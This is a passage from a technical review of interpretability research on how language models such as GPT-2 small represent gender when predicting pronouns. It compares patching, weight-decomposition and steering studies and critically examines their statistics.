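All three methods had five of their top ten heads in common, and most of the heads they found were in the last four layers. DiffMask+ chose four heads that neither of the other methods did, possibly because only DiffMask+ penalizes side effects on other words.

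The researchers then retrained only the heads they had found, on text with equal numbers of masculine and feminine pronouns. On CrowS-Pairs, a benchmark of paired sentences in which one is more stereotyped, the model's preference for the stereotyped sentence fell from 58% to 55% with the DiffMask+ heads and stayed at 58% with ten random heads. On WinoBias, a benchmark that pairs pronouns with occupations, it fell from 63% to 62% with the located heads and to 61% with random ones. These results give only mixed support to the idea that the bias is in these heads.

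### Why the locations differ

The three searches disagree about where gender is, although all of them used GPT-2 small. They also used different sentences and changed different things:

| Study | Prompt | Comparison | What the researchers replaced | Main heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vig and colleagues | "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she" | The same sentence with "he" | Attention weights from the last word | Layers 4 and 5 |
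| *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* | "So Sarah is a really nice person, isn't" | "That person is…" | Connections between components, by position | 0.4, 4.3, 6.0, 9.7, 10.9 |
| *Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias* | "The nurse said that" | "The man said that" | Outputs at the last position | Mostly the last four layers |

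*Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias* attributes the disagreement to a difference in datasets. In the nurse-and-farmer sentence, the last word is already "she", so no head has to bring gender to that position. The model has to determine whom "she" refers to, and the middle-layer heads seem to help with that. In "The nurse said that", the model has to produce the pronoun, so some head has to carry gender from "nurse" to the last word.

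The positions the researchers patched explain another part of it. Heads 4.3 and 6.0 act at "is", in the middle of the sentence, so an experiment that patches only the last position can't find them, even if the pronoun depends on them. The late heads and the middle heads may therefore be two stages of one process.

The comparison prompt also affects the result, and *Beyond Patching* (2026) tried to avoid using one. Its method runs the model on several paraphrases of each prompt, computes how the model's weights would have to change to improve the answer, and looks for directions of change that the prompts share. Among the twelve tasks tested in GPT-2 small, the gender tasks formed a cluster. Heads specialized for one task or a family of tasks were in layers 7 to 11, and none were in layers 3 to 6, which contain heads 4.3 and 6.0.

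The late heads don't necessarily specialize in gender, because a component can be important for pronouns without having gender as its main function. The method also measured how much different sets of components raised the logit difference on each task. The biggest rises on the gender tasks came from nine general-purpose components that helped with all twelve tasks. They raised the logit difference by 4.51 on the gender-bias task and 1.82 on the gendered-pronoun task. Two components that the method had identified as specialists in subject-verb agreement, as in "the keys are", raised it by 2.20 and 0.95 on the same two tasks, more than on any of the three agreement tasks.

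### When a name implies gender and when the text states it

Even for one kind of question, the important heads may depend on whether a name implies the gender or the text states it. In 2026, a student posted an informal study of GPT-2 small on an online forum, using two sets of 20 prompts. In one set, the names implied gender, as in "Alice gave Bob the book because", where the expected pronoun was "she", referring to Alice. In the other, the names were neutral and the text stated the gender, as in "Alex, who is female, gave Jordan the book because".

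Patching on the first set of prompts identified five heads: 7.1, 4.11, 9.5, 7.3 and 8.3. Setting the outputs of all five to zero moved the average logit difference, correct pronoun minus incorrect, from +0.107 to −0.038. On the prompts that stated the gender, the same ablation raised the logit difference by 0.067. Patching on those prompts also identified five heads, but only 9.5 and 7.3 were in both sets. Ablating the second set also raised the logit difference, by 0.117, so the study didn't find the heads that the model needs when the text states the gender.

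One reading is that GPT-2 small uses one mechanism to look up the typical gender of a name and another to read a statement such as "who is female". If so, a graded response to names would tell us little about how the model handles "my sister Robin". The evidence is thin, though, for several reasons:

- The reversal is tiny. A logit difference of 0.107 gives the correct pronoun 53% of the two pronouns' combined probability, and −0.038 gives it 49%.
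- With 20 prompts per set, the gap between 75% accuracy on the implied-gender prompts and 70% on the others is a single prompt.
- The expected answer is debatable. "Alice gave Bob the book because he asked for it" is a perfectly good sentence, so the task partly tests whether the model prefers the giver.
- The baseline for the stated-gender prompts is inconsistent. The study reports it as +0.574, but the results of the ablations imply about +0.29.

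In the same study, ablating heads 7.3 and 9.5 together lowered the logit difference from 0.107 to 0.023, even though their direct contributions to the logits favour the wrong pronoun, by 0.790 and 0.539. The student suggested that the heads suppress a competing signal in later layers but didn't test this.

None of the five heads belongs to the 2023 pronoun circuit, which may be because the two tasks differ. The tag question contains one name, so the model only has to retrieve a gender. The "because" sentences contain two names, usually of different genders, so the model also has to choose between two people.

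Larger experiments on indirect objects show that changing a prompt's wording can change the circuit. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, developed a method called ACC++ that traces a separate circuit for each prompt from a single run, without a comparison prompt. It starts with the heads that affect the answer directly. To find what causes each head to attend to a particular word, it splits the head's QK matrix into singular directions and lists what each earlier component writes along each direction. It then removes these contributions, most influential first, until the head's attention to the word falls below a threshold. The removed contributions are the signals that caused the attention, and the method repeats the process for the heads that wrote them.

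In GPT-2 small, the indirect-object circuits fell into two groups according to the order of the names. Head 9.9 copies the right name to the output in both groups, but different signals direct its attention in each. When the indirect object comes second, as in "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four earlier heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair. When the indirect object comes first, head 9.9 relies on more general cues about parallel structure. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, the circuits fell into groups according to surface wording instead.

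Franco and colleagues also traced circuits for the gendered-pronoun task. They report the circuits' size and their overlap with earlier circuits, but do not report any grouping by wording. In GPT-2 small, the gendered-pronoun circuits had 27 components on average, compared with 85 for indirect objects. Most of the signals used a single singular direction.

A signal that occupies one direction could still be either graded or discrete. These signals explain where a head attends, but its gender code also depends on what it writes. ACC++ also doesn't trace what caused an MLP to write a signal. In the 2023 circuit, gender passes through MLP 7 on its way to heads 9.7 and 10.9, so a trace back from those heads would lose it there. It is an open question whether head 10.9 receives gender in the same form from "Mary", "the nurse" and "who is female".

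### Translation models and the masculine default

Translation from English into Italian is a different test, because Italian often requires a gender for nouns that have none in English. In "The analyst consulted with the librarian because she knows a lot about books", only "she" shows that the librarian is a woman, so the Italian should be "la bibliotecaria". With "he", it should be "il bibliotecario".

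Manna, Alishahi and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Paying Attention to Her?*, tested three translation models, OPUS-MT, NLLB-200 and mBART, on a standard set of such sentences. They introduced minimal pair accuracy, the share of sentence pairs in which the model gets the gender right for both "he" and "she". A model that always follows the stereotype would get only one sentence of each pair right and score zero.

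| Model | Both sentences of a pair right | Men right, against stereotype | Women right, against stereotype | Correct pairs about jobs stereotyped as female |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS-MT | 6.1% | 59.1% | 9.2% | 82.3% |
| NLLB-200 | 30.2% | 70.4% | 24.2% | 69.1% |
| mBART | 38.5% | 71.9% | 35.9% | 61.9% |

"He" often overrides a female stereotype, but "she" rarely overrides a male one. None of the models produced the feminine form for a mechanic referred to as "she". This pattern is consistent with a masculine default in the output.

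To look for heads that respond to gender cues, Manna and colleagues measured the attention weight from the profession noun to the pronoun in the encoder, the part of the model that reads the English sentence. They used only the pairs that a model had translated correctly. The sentences average about 13 words, so a head that spread its attention evenly would give the pronoun a weight of about 0.08, and they looked for heads well above that. OPUS-MT had one such head, in layer 2, and the other two models had at least two each, in deeper layers.

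Feminine pronouns drew attention from a few heads, while masculine pronouns drew weaker attention from more heads, especially in OPUS-MT and mBART. In NLLB-200, some heads responded more to feminine pronouns and others more to masculine ones.

If a model uses a feminine-marked code, some heads should react strongly to "she" and no comparable heads should react to "he". OPUS-MT and mBART roughly fit this pattern, while NLLB-200 looks more like a model with separate "he" and "she" features. Manna and colleagues connect the pattern to two earlier studies of language models that pointed to masculine as the default and to more localized processing of feminine signals. These are the 2019 LSTM study, which found a higher built-in score for "he", and a 2022 case study by Van der Wal and colleagues of how gender bias develops in an English language model. The Dutch BERT result points the same way,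 but it is not fully independent because two of the same researchers worked on it.

The attention patterns are still weak evidence for a feminine-marked code in the heads. Most of the correct pairs involve jobs stereotyped as female, so "she" usually matches the stereotype and "he" usually conflicts with it. The stronger response to "she" could come from that match. OPUS-MT got only about a hundred pairs right, and fewer than twenty of them involved jobs stereotyped as male, which is too few to separate the two explanations.

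Attention weights also don't show what a head writes. A head that attends equally to "he" and "she" would still have a feminine-marked code if its OV matrix wrote something only for "she". And a head that attends more to "she" may write nothing that affects the translation. Manna and colleagues caution that they did not establish a causal link, and they recommend activation patching as a next step.

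A localized response also does not show whether the code is graded, because these weights are averages over many sentences, and averaging can make an on-off response look graded.

### What whole-head results leave out

Patching a whole head replaces all 768 numbers that it writes at a position. When "That person" replaces "Mary", those numbers can change because the sentence no longer mentions a woman or because it no longer contains a name. A large effect shows that something in the head's output affects the pronoun. To find out whether it is gender, researchers have to separate the output into directions, as Ahmad and colleagues did for head 10.9.

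Swapping "Mary" for "David" compares only two values of gender, so even if nothing else changes, it can't show whether a head represents gender as graded or discrete. The same is true of any search that uses only clearly male or female names.

There is some evidence that the output of whole models reflects degrees of gender association. In Vig and colleagues' data, the size of the total effect for each profession, on a log scale, had a correlation of 0.35 to 0.45 with people's ratings of how strongly the profession is associated with one gender. But a group of on-off heads with different thresholds could also produce this correlation.

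DiffMask+ comes closest to testing the form of the code, although its purpose was only to rank heads. During training, it replaces each head's output $h$ with a mixture

$$h' = (1 - m)\,h + m\,\tilde{h}$$

where $\tilde{h}$ is the head's output on the comparison prompt and $m$ is between 0 and 1. With "nurse" and "man" as the pair, $m = 0.5$ puts the output halfway between the two. Recording the logit difference as $m$ rises from 0 to 1 would give a dose-response curve for each head. *Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias* used the learned values of $m$ to choose the top ten heads and did not report such curves.

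## Gender directions found by decomposing head weights

To find out which part of a head's output concerns gender, researchers can split the head's OV matrix into directions and study them one at a time. Ahmad and colleagues did this for GPT-2 small and found that heads 9.7 and 10.9, the last two heads in the 2023 pronoun circuit, each contain directions that raise or lower the scores of gendered words.

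### Splitting an OV matrix

A head in GPT-2 small has weights and also biases, which are constants it adds whatever the input. Singular value decomposition works on a single matrix, so Ahmad and colleagues first put the biases into the OV matrix as an extra row. They also put a 1 in front of the attention-weighted mix of word vectors, making it 769 numbers long. Multiplying this vector by the larger matrix gives exactly what the head writes.

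The decomposition then rewrites the matrix as a sum:

$$W_{OV} = \sum_k \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^{\top}$$

Here $u_k$ is a direction the head reads, $v_k$ is the direction it writes in response, and the singular value $\sigma_k$ is the fixed strength of the link between them. The reading directions are at right angles to one another, and so are the writing directions. The terms are numbered from zero, strongest first, so "10.9 SV0" means the strongest term of head 10.9. Each head has 65 terms, 64 from the dimension of its internal vectors and one from the biases.

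If $z$ is the mixed vector with the 1 in front, the head writes

$$\sum_k \sigma_k\, (z \cdot u_k)\, v_k$$

and $z \cdot u_k$ is the activation. The toy head described earlier has a single term, with $\sigma = 2$.

The added 1 is the source of the constant that can shift the zero point of an activation.

To label a direction, Ahmad and colleagues multiplied $v_k$ by the unembedding matrix, which gives a score for every word in the vocabulary. A positive activation raises the logits of the highest-scoring words, and a negative one lowers them. Ahmad and colleagues call these fixed patterns of scores "logit receptors". The labels are most reliable for late heads, whose output goes almost straight to the logits. Later components transform the output of a middle head such as 6.0, so a direction in that head could encode gender without giving any pronoun a high score. Their published selection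 of gender directions includes none from 4.3 or 6.0.

### Choosing the directions that the task needs

To find out which directions matter for pronouns, Ahmad and colleagues gave each one a mask, a number $m_k$ between 0 and 1. They ran each prompt alongside a corrupted version, a similar sentence with a different correct answer. If a direction's activation is $a_k$ on the real prompt and $a'_k$ on the corrupted one, the masked model uses

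$$m_k a_k + (1 - m_k)\, a'_k$$

DiffMask+ mixed whole heads in this way, while this method mixes one direction at a time. The masks for the QK matrices only scale each direction up or down, because mixing two sets of attention scores inside one softmax would make them interfere with each other.

The researchers then adjusted the masks on 1,000 training prompts, with the model's own weights frozen, to minimize

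$$\mathrm{KL}\left[\,p \,\|\, p_M\right] + \lambda \sum_k m_k$$

The KL divergence measures how far the masked model's next-word probabilities, $p_M$, are from the original model's, $p$, and is zero when the two are identical. The second term adds a small penalty for every direction that stays on.

On the gendered-pronoun task, the method pruned 96.8% of the directions, counting a direction as pruned if its mask ended below 0.01. Accuracy was 0.75 with the pruned model and 0.77 with the full one, a difference smaller than the reported spread of 0.04. The KL divergence was 0.13. The heads and MLPs have about 37,000 directions in total, so roughly 1,200 remained, far more than the handful that Ahmad and colleagues interpret. The learned selection also matched the model's behaviour much better than choosing the directions with the largest singular values did.

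The masks don't show whether a direction is graded, because each mask has one value for all sentences and so measures how much a direction matters across the dataset. The masks also miss constant contributions. If a direction has the same activation on the real and the corrupted prompt, swapping the activations changes nothing, so the penalty pushes the mask to zero, even if the direction strongly favours "she" in every sentence.

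### What the directions do on "he" and "she" prompts

Ahmad and colleagues report eight directions related to gender or number. The "output gap" in the table, calculated from their reported values, is $\sigma$ times the difference between the two mean activations. It measures how far the head's output moves along the direction when the prompt changes from masculine to feminine.

| Direction | Highest-scoring words | $\sigma$ | Mean on "he" prompts | Mean on "she" prompts | Output gap | Mask |
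|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.9 SV0 | her, she, herself | 9.15 | −0.273 | +0.652 | 8.5 | 1.00 |
| 10.9 SV1 | her, she, herself | 7.87 | −0.241 | +0.512 | 5.9 | 0.82 |
| 9.7 SV1 | his, he, himself | 8.87 | +0.115 | −0.453 | 5.0 | 1.00 |
| 11.8 SV6 | his, him, he | 6.52 | +0.134 | −0.412 | 3.6 | 1.00 |
| 9.7 SV0 | their, they | 9.23 | −0.334 | −0.174 | 1.5 | 1.00 |
| 11.8 SV23 | their, they | 4.32 | −0.278 | −0.143 | 0.6 | 0.87 |
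| 11.7 SV0 | herself, her, hers | 22.07 | +0.755 | +0.774 | 0.4 | 0.00001 |
| 6.3 SV30 | they, them, their | 4.64 | −0.196 | −0.114 | 0.4 | 1.00 |

The activation of 11.7 SV0 is almost the same on both kinds of prompt, with a gap of 0.019, about one standard deviation. Its output gap is 0.4, against 8.5 for 10.9 SV0, whose singular value is less than half as large. Yet a search of the weights for gender would probably pick 11.7 SV0 first, because it has the largest singular value in the table and its top words are all feminine. The words a direction promotes therefore show what it can do when active, but not whether the model uses it to tell "he" from "she".

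Direction 11.7 SV0 still has an output of length about 17 on every prompt (22.07 × 0.76), so it raises the scores of feminine words whether the sentence is about David or Mary. This makes it part of the baseline difference between the two pronouns. Some of this output could come from the bias constant, which doesn't depend on the text.

The output gap doesn't fully explain the masks. Direction 6.3 SV30 has a mask of 1.00, even though its gap is as small as that of 11.7 SV0. One likely reason is that five more layers can read and amplify what head 6.3 writes, while only the last MLP comes after head 11.7.

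The gap also measures only length along a direction. To convert it into a change in the logit difference, one would have to multiply it by how much more the direction favours "she" than "he" and by the layer normalization scaling factor. Ahmad and colleagues list each direction's top words but not how much more it favours "she" than "he".

### Two tight clusters

For the four directions at the top of the table, the activations form two tight clusters. In 10.9 SV0, the cluster means are more than twenty standard deviations apart. Names with a clear gender could produce these clusters even if the axis were perfectly graded. Every prompt also follows the same template (a name, a compliment and "isn't"), which removes most other sources of variation.

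The tightness of the clusters would still be informative if the names in each group differed in how strongly they signal gender. Suppose the activation of 10.9 SV0 were proportional to the log-odds of a name's gender, as expected of a graded signal feeding straight into the logits. The log-odds are 4.6 for a name that is 99% female and 2.2 for one that is 90% female. If the two cluster means stood for names that are 99% male and 99% female, these two female names would differ in activation by 0.24, about six times the observed standard deviation of 0.04. Such narrow clusters would then suggest that something in or before the head had flattened the differences between names. But if all the names are 99% male or 99% female, a graded signal would also produce narrow clusters. Ahmad and colleagues don't report activations for individual names, so the data don't distinguish these cases.

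In all four directions, the mean for "she" prompts is two to four times as far from zero as the mean for "he" prompts. A feminine-marked code would produce this pattern, with "Mary" moving the activation far from its resting point and "David" hardly moving it. But the resting point is unknown because of the bias constant, and if it were halfway between the clusters, the two names would move the activation equally far in opposite directions. Measuring the activation on a few gender-neutral prompts would show where the resting point is.

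### The sign of a direction

The distinction between a "he direction" and a "she direction" is partly arbitrary. Flipping the signs of both $u_k$ and $v_k$ leaves their product unchanged, so the decomposition can return either version. If 9.7 SV1 were flipped, its activation would be +0.453 on "she" prompts and −0.115 on "he" prompts, and its top words would be those that currently have the lowest scores.

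If those lowest-scoring words are "she" and "her", then 9.7 SV1 and 10.9 SV0 are the same kind of two-ended axis, and only the sign convention makes one look masculine and the other feminine. If they are unrelated words, 9.7 SV1 is a masculine direction that the head reduces for women. The table lists only the highest-scoring words, so it doesn't show which is the case. Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, avoid this problem by treating each singular vector as unoriented and interpreting both signs separately.

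A direction in GPT-2 small can have a distinct effect at each end. In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) decomposed the heads in the indirect-object circuit that signal which of the two names not to copy. One direction in head 8.10 has activations on both sides of zero. When they replaced the head's output with points along this direction, one end made a later head avoid the first name and the other end made it avoid the second, whichever name was the right answer. The matching evidence for gender would be that the "he" end promotes "he", rather than only failing to promote "she".

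### Separate features can look like one axis

Even a true two-ended singular direction doesn't rule out separate "he" and "she" features, because the decomposition can merge them. Suppose a head writes a vector $h$ that favours "he" when it reads a masculine feature $m$, and a vector $s$ that favours "she" when it reads a feminine feature $f$. Suppose also that both links have strength 1, that $m$ and $f$ are orthogonal, and that $h$ and $s$ overlap with a cosine of 0.6 because both pronouns are third-person and singular.

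The writing directions that the decomposition returns must be at right angles, so they can't be $h$ and $s$. They are the sum and the difference:

- The sum, $h + s$, has a singular value of $\sqrt{1.6} = 1.26$. It raises both pronouns, and its activation is the same for "David" as for "Mary".
- The difference, $s - h$, has a singular value of $\sqrt{0.4} = 0.63$. Its activation is +0.71 for "Mary" and −0.71 for "David".

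If a head has two one-sided features, one for each gender, its singular directions can be their sum, a general pronoun direction, and their difference, a two-ended gender axis. The activations of 10.9 SV0 on either side of zero fit both this kind of mixture and a real gender axis. A prompt that activated both features equally could distinguish the two explanations, because a mixture would give a large activation on the sum and none on the difference. A sentence with no gender cue would give zero on both.

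The decomposition can also split one feature across several singular vectors. In head 10.9, both SV0 and SV1 have feminine top words, and both activate more strongly on "she" prompts. Counting only these two, going from a "he" prompt to a "she" prompt changes the head's output by 8.5 units along SV0's writing direction and 5.9 along SV1's. The combined change is about 10.3 units long and 35 degrees from SV0, so the head's gender axis lies between the two singular directions. Cho and colleagues list among the method's limits that a singular vector can carry several meanings and that one feature can need several vectors.

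Near-equal singular values are also a problem. If two values were exactly equal, any rotation of their two directions in the plane they span would give an equally valid decomposition. In head 9.7, the "their" direction has a value of 9.23 and the "his" direction 8.87, only 4% apart. A small change in the weights could mix these directions substantially, so it is safer to analyze the plane they span than either direction alone.

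### Directions for "they"

Three of the eight directions favour "they" and its forms. If the model put "they" halfway between "he" and "she" on one axis, it wouldn't need separate directions to write it. In head 9.7, "their" is on SV0 and "his" is on SV1. The right angle between these directions isn't evidence that they are independent, because the decomposition forces it. However, the activations are negative for both genders on all three "they" directions, while they change sign between genders on the four gender directions with large gaps.

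The negative activations lower "they" in every sentence. "Isn't they" is ungrammatical whatever the person's gender, so these directions may track grammatical number. The activations are more negative on "he" prompts, by 0.08 to 0.16, so gender has some effect on them. No prompt in the dataset has "they" as its answer, so the activations for a person whose pronoun is "they" are unknown. Separating number from gender would require sentences such as "Robin and Sam are great friends, aren't" and "Robin, who uses they, is a great friend".

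### Starting from the pronouns

Dunefsky and Cohan (2024), in *Observable Propagation*, work in the opposite direction. They begin with the difference between two pronouns and ask what a head would have to read to change it. Let $n$ be a list with +1 at "she", −1 at "he" and 0 at every other word. Multiplying the logits by $n$ gives the logit difference, and Dunefsky and Cohan call any such weighted sum of logits an observable. If a head attends to a word with vector $x$ with weight $a$, its direct contribution to the logit difference is

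$$a\, x\, W_{OV} W_U\, n = a\,(x \cdot y), \qquad y = W_{OV} W_U\, n$$

where $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix. The vector $y$ comes from the weights alone, without any text. For the toy head it is (4, 0), so "Mary", with a gender number of 0.8, contributes 3.2 times the attention weight.

The vector $y$ is a weighted sum of all the head's reading directions, and each weight is $\sigma_k$ times the amount by which $v_k$ favours "she" over "he". The method therefore works even if no singular direction is a gender feature, so it can also find head 10.9's diagonal axis. But an observable that subtracts "he" from "she" always produces one axis, so it can't show whether the model stores one feature or two.

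Dunefsky and Cohan tested the method on GPT-Neo-1.3B, a model with 24 layers of 16 heads. They expected heads with a longer $y$ to matter more for pronouns, and compared the lengths with the heads' effects in a patching experiment on pairs of male and female prompts. Three of the four heads with the longest vectors also had the three largest effects. The fourth, head 18.11, had the longest vector but a small effect. Like direction 11.7 SV0 in GPT-2 small, it can write gender but writes little on these prompts, possibly because its QK matrix makes it attend elsewhere.

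The method also covers chains of heads by multiplying their OV matrices together. It replaces an MLP with a linear approximation, taken at a point between a male-name input and a female-name input where the pronoun difference is zero. This assumes that the MLP's response is graded. If the MLP worked as a switch, the approximation would still treat its response as proportional everywhere, based only on the slope at the switching point.

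### The same direction for pronouns and occupations

Dunefsky and Cohan then built a second observable, the scores of "nurse", "teacher" and "secretary" minus those of "programmer", "engineer" and "doctor", for prompts such as "My friend [name] is an excellent". They traced both observables back to the name along the path through head 6.6 and then head 9.1. The two resulting vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.966, or 0.977 when the path also included the second MLP. GPT-Neo-1.3B seems to use nearly the same property of a name to choose a pronoun and to predict an occupation.

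To test whether the vectors predict the model's output, they ran 600 prompts for each task, putting 100 traditionally male and 100 traditionally female names into three templates. Each name's activation along the vector correlated with the output, with an $r^2$ of 0.947 for pronouns and 0.88 for occupations. For pronouns, a regression needed 60 training prompts to do as well.

Either a graded code or two separate clusters could produce an $r^2$ this high. If the male and female names were ten within-gender standard deviations apart on both measures, and the activation was uncorrelated with the output within each gender, the $r^2$ would still be 0.92. The correlation among female names only, or among male names only, would help distinguish the two cases, but Dunefsky and Cohan report only the overall correlation.

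They also looked for the words in about a million tokens of ordinary text that lie furthest along the occupation vector in either direction. At the feminine end were mainly female names, such as "Rita" and "Catherine", and name endings, such as "ine" and "ia". At the other end were mostly male nouns, such as "husband", "brother" and "son", along with "his" and "male". If the code marked only the feminine, one would expect miscellaneous words there instead. This is better evidence for a two-ended axis than anything in the GPT-2 table, because the words came from ordinary text and the researchers didn't sort them into two groups beforehand. However, the result covers only one reading direction in one model, and the ranking doesn't show how far below neutral words the male words lie.

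### When singular directions line up with features

Interpreting singular directions as gender directions assumes that they correspond to the features a model uses. Ahmad and colleagues say that this assumption lacks a formal justification, and the ACC++ tracing method also relies on it. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (Franco, Loughridge and Crovella, 2026) looks for a justification.

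They added an attention head to a toy network of the kind used to study superposition, with 20 features in 10 dimensions. They trained the head to attend whenever one chosen feature was present in the attending word and another in the attended word. Before they added the head, the 20 features formed ten opposite pairs. After training, the head's QK matrix had a single large singular value, and its reading directions for the two words matched the two chosen features. Those features had also moved to right angles with all the others. When they trained the head to match 20 pairs of features, in a network with 100 features in 50 dimensions, the reading directions matched the features for all 20 pairs, and the singular values followed the order of importance the researchers had set.

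Their theorem covers the case of one pair. If $x$ and $y$ are the directions of the two features, the QK matrix ends up with one pair of singular vectors:

$$u \propto \Sigma_X^{-1} x, \qquad v \propto \Sigma_Y^{-1} y$$

The matrix $\Sigma_X$ is the sum of $w w^{\top}$ over the features $w$ that can occur in the attending word, so it describes the directions in which those features are concentrated. $\Sigma_Y$ does the same for the attended word. If the features are spread evenly in all directions, the correction disappears and the singular vectors equal the features exactly.

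To illustrate the correction in two dimensions, let the feminine feature be (1, 0) and a "first name" feature be (0.6, 0.8), which have a cosine of 0.6. The formula gives the singular vector (0.8, −0.6), which has a cosine of 0.8 with the feminine feature and 0 with the first-name feature, so the head responds to femininity and ignores whether the word is a name. The singular vector doesn't match the feminine feature, but the activation along it is exactly 0.8 times that feature's strength, so it would measure degree without distortion. An imperfect match between directions and features is therefore less harmful to the graded question than it might seem.

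Features in real models are spread unevenly. When the researchers made the toy features nearly as uneven as those they estimated for GPT-2, the mean cosine between features and singular vectors stayed above 0.75.

Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so Franco and colleagues tested indirectly whether singular vectors match features. If they do, and only a few features cause a head to attend to a word, then only a few singular directions should account for the attention. In Pythia-160M, on the indirect-object task, one to four directions were typically enough, and the number fell during training. The pattern disappeared when the researchers rotated the singular vectors at random while keeping the singular values. The directions that contributed most often had some of the smallest singular values, which is a further reason not to judge a direction by its $\sigma$.

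All of this concerns QK matrices, but the gender directions in heads 9.7, 10.9 and 11.8 come from OV matrices, to which the theorem doesn't apply. The two are also trained to do different things. A QK matrix has to score pairs of features that occur together, while an OV matrix has to turn its input into something useful for later components. The useful outputs need not be at right angles, and in the invented "he" and "she" head above they aren't.

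Other work gives some support to reading meaning from OV directions. Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, decomposed the OV matrices of CLIP, a model that relates images to text, and described each writing direction as a sum of a few phrases. The phrases for one direction were shades of red, and those for another were "late december", "winterwear" and "barren trees in winter". The researchers used sums because the nearest single phrase can miss part of the meaning, as when a direction for a red apple is labelled only "red" or only "apple". The top-word lists for GPT-2 small can miss meaning in the same way, since a direction labelled "her, she, herself" could also encode something that no single word expresses.

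Gender can also appear on the QK side. Cho and colleagues used an automated procedure to explain singular vectors in Llama 3.2-1B. In one layer 6 head, it found a direction that responds to the word "he" in the attended text and a paired direction that responds to pronouns that show possession or refer to people. The strength of a gender signal could determine where such a head attends, which is the condition for the attention switch described earlier. The explanations predicted the vectors' activations with scores of 1.00 and 0.93, compared with 0.14 for random guessing, but Cho and colleagues warn that the procedure can also produce plausible explanations for random directions.

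The size of an activation may also reflect something other than gender. Cho and colleagues measured the information in each of 800 words by how far the word shifts the model's answers to 150 questions. More informative words, such as a famous person's name, tended to extend further along the main reading directions of the OV matrices. A rare or famous woman's name might therefore give a larger activation on a gender direction than a common name that is equally feminine. An experiment that varies how feminine names are would have to keep their frequency and fame roughly constant.

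## What happens to pronouns when the activation is changed

The activations of the gender directions in heads 9.7, 10.9 and 11.8 fall into two tight groups, one for "he" prompts and one for "she" prompts. This grouping doesn't show whether the model uses the activations, so Ahmad and colleagues overwrote them and measured the effect on the pronoun scores. They varied the strength of the change to produce a dose-response curve.

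### The swap

For each gender direction they had found by decomposing the head weights, they computed the mean activation on "he" prompts and on "she" prompts. They then ran a prompt and replaced the activation of each direction with the other gender's mean. This changes the residual stream by

$$\Delta R = s \sum_k (a'_k - a_k)\,\sigma_k\, v_k$$

Here $a_k$ is the activation on this prompt, $a'_k$ is the mean activation for the other gender, and $\sigma_k$ and $v_k$ are the direction's singular value and writing direction. The scale $s$ is 1 for a plain swap, and larger values amplify the change. After the final layer, they added $\Delta R$ to the residual stream at the last position and recomputed the logits.

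If the prompt about David has an activation of exactly −0.273 on 10.9 SV0, the "he" mean, then swapping it to the "she" mean of 0.652 raises it by 0.925. The singular value is 9.15, so this plain swap (scale 1) adds 9.15 × 0.925 = 8.5 units along the direction that promotes "her" and "she". Scale 2 adds 16.9 units, as if the activation had risen to 1.58, and scale 5 adds 42.3 units, as if it had risen to 4.35. On real "she" prompts the activation stays within about 0.04 of 0.652, so only scale 1 gives a value that the model produces on its own.

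The researchers changed the activation of head 9.7 at a point followed only by layer normalization and the unembedding matrix. Layers 10 and 11 therefore never process the new activation, and MLPs 10 and 11, which have the largest direct effect on the output in the 2023 pronoun circuit, keep their original outputs. This makes a nearly straight dose-response line likely, however the rest of the network treats gender. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) describes the step from the residual stream to the logits as approximately linear, so adding a direction adds that direction's own word scores.

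### A slope in the logits and a step in the choices

The experiment used 150 "he" prompts and 156 "she" prompts. In the table, the logit difference is the score of the correct pronoun minus the score of the other, so a negative value means the wrong pronoun has the higher score.

| Scale | Logit difference, "he" prompts | Flips to "she" | Logit difference, "she" prompts | Flips to "he" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
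| No change | +2.53 | | +2.84 | |
| 1 | −1.10 | 83.5% | +1.01 | 4.7% |
| 2 | −3.82 | 100% | −1.73 | 67.0% |
| 5 | −11.80 | 100% | −9.87 | 100% |
| 10 | −23.96 | 100% | −22.37 | 100% |
| 20 | −42.31 | 100% | −40.82 | 100% |

The flip rates cover only prompts on which the model's first choice was the correct pronoun before the activation was changed. The percentages are consistent with 79 such prompts for "he" and 106 for "she".

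The logit differences fall steadily, while the pronoun choices switch almost all at once. On "he" prompts, every choice has flipped by scale 2, but the logit difference drops by another 8 points between scales 2 and 5. As with probabilities, a gradual change in the logits is enough to produce this abrupt switch, so we can't conclude from the flip rates that the code is discrete.

Ahmad and colleagues write that the interventions flip pronoun predictions with "perfect accuracy". That holds from scale 2 on "he" prompts and from scale 5 on "she" prompts, where the activations are far outside their natural range. Results from such amplified changes can mislead. *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an effect that was already complete at a strength of 0.5, although the researchers had validated the direction only up to 0.25. It warns that a large push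 can act as an "answer-token button", forcing a particular output regardless of what the model has computed.

At natural strength, the directions account for about half of the gender signal. Turning a typical "he" prompt into a typical "she" prompt would move the logit difference by 2.53 + 2.84 = 5.4. The plain swap moves it by 3.63 on "he" prompts and 1.83 on "she" prompts, an average of 2.7. The other half presumably comes from other components, including the late MLPs, and from what later layers do with the output of head 9.7.

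### An offset of 0.9

The first unit of scale has a different effect from the rest. Going from scale 1 to scale 2 lowers the logit difference by 2.72 on "he" prompts and 2.74 on "she" prompts. Under the formula, every unit of scale has the same effect, so the first unit should also lower it by about 2.7, but the published drops are 3.63 on "he" prompts and 1.83 on "she" prompts.

Both are off by 0.9 towards "she". The same 0.9 error appears when Ahmad and colleagues swap only the masculine directions on "he" prompts, and when they swap only the feminine directions on "she" prompts, although those changes are much smaller. A constant difference between how they computed the baseline logits and the changed ones would explain this, but they don't mention one.

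If the baseline values are right, a plain swap brings the model's preference to roughly zero on both kinds of prompt (−0.2 for "he" and +0.1 for "she"), cancelling it without reversing it. The difference in flip rates, 83.5% on "he" prompts and 4.7% on "she" prompts, would then be mostly an artefact and not good evidence that the model treats the two genders differently.

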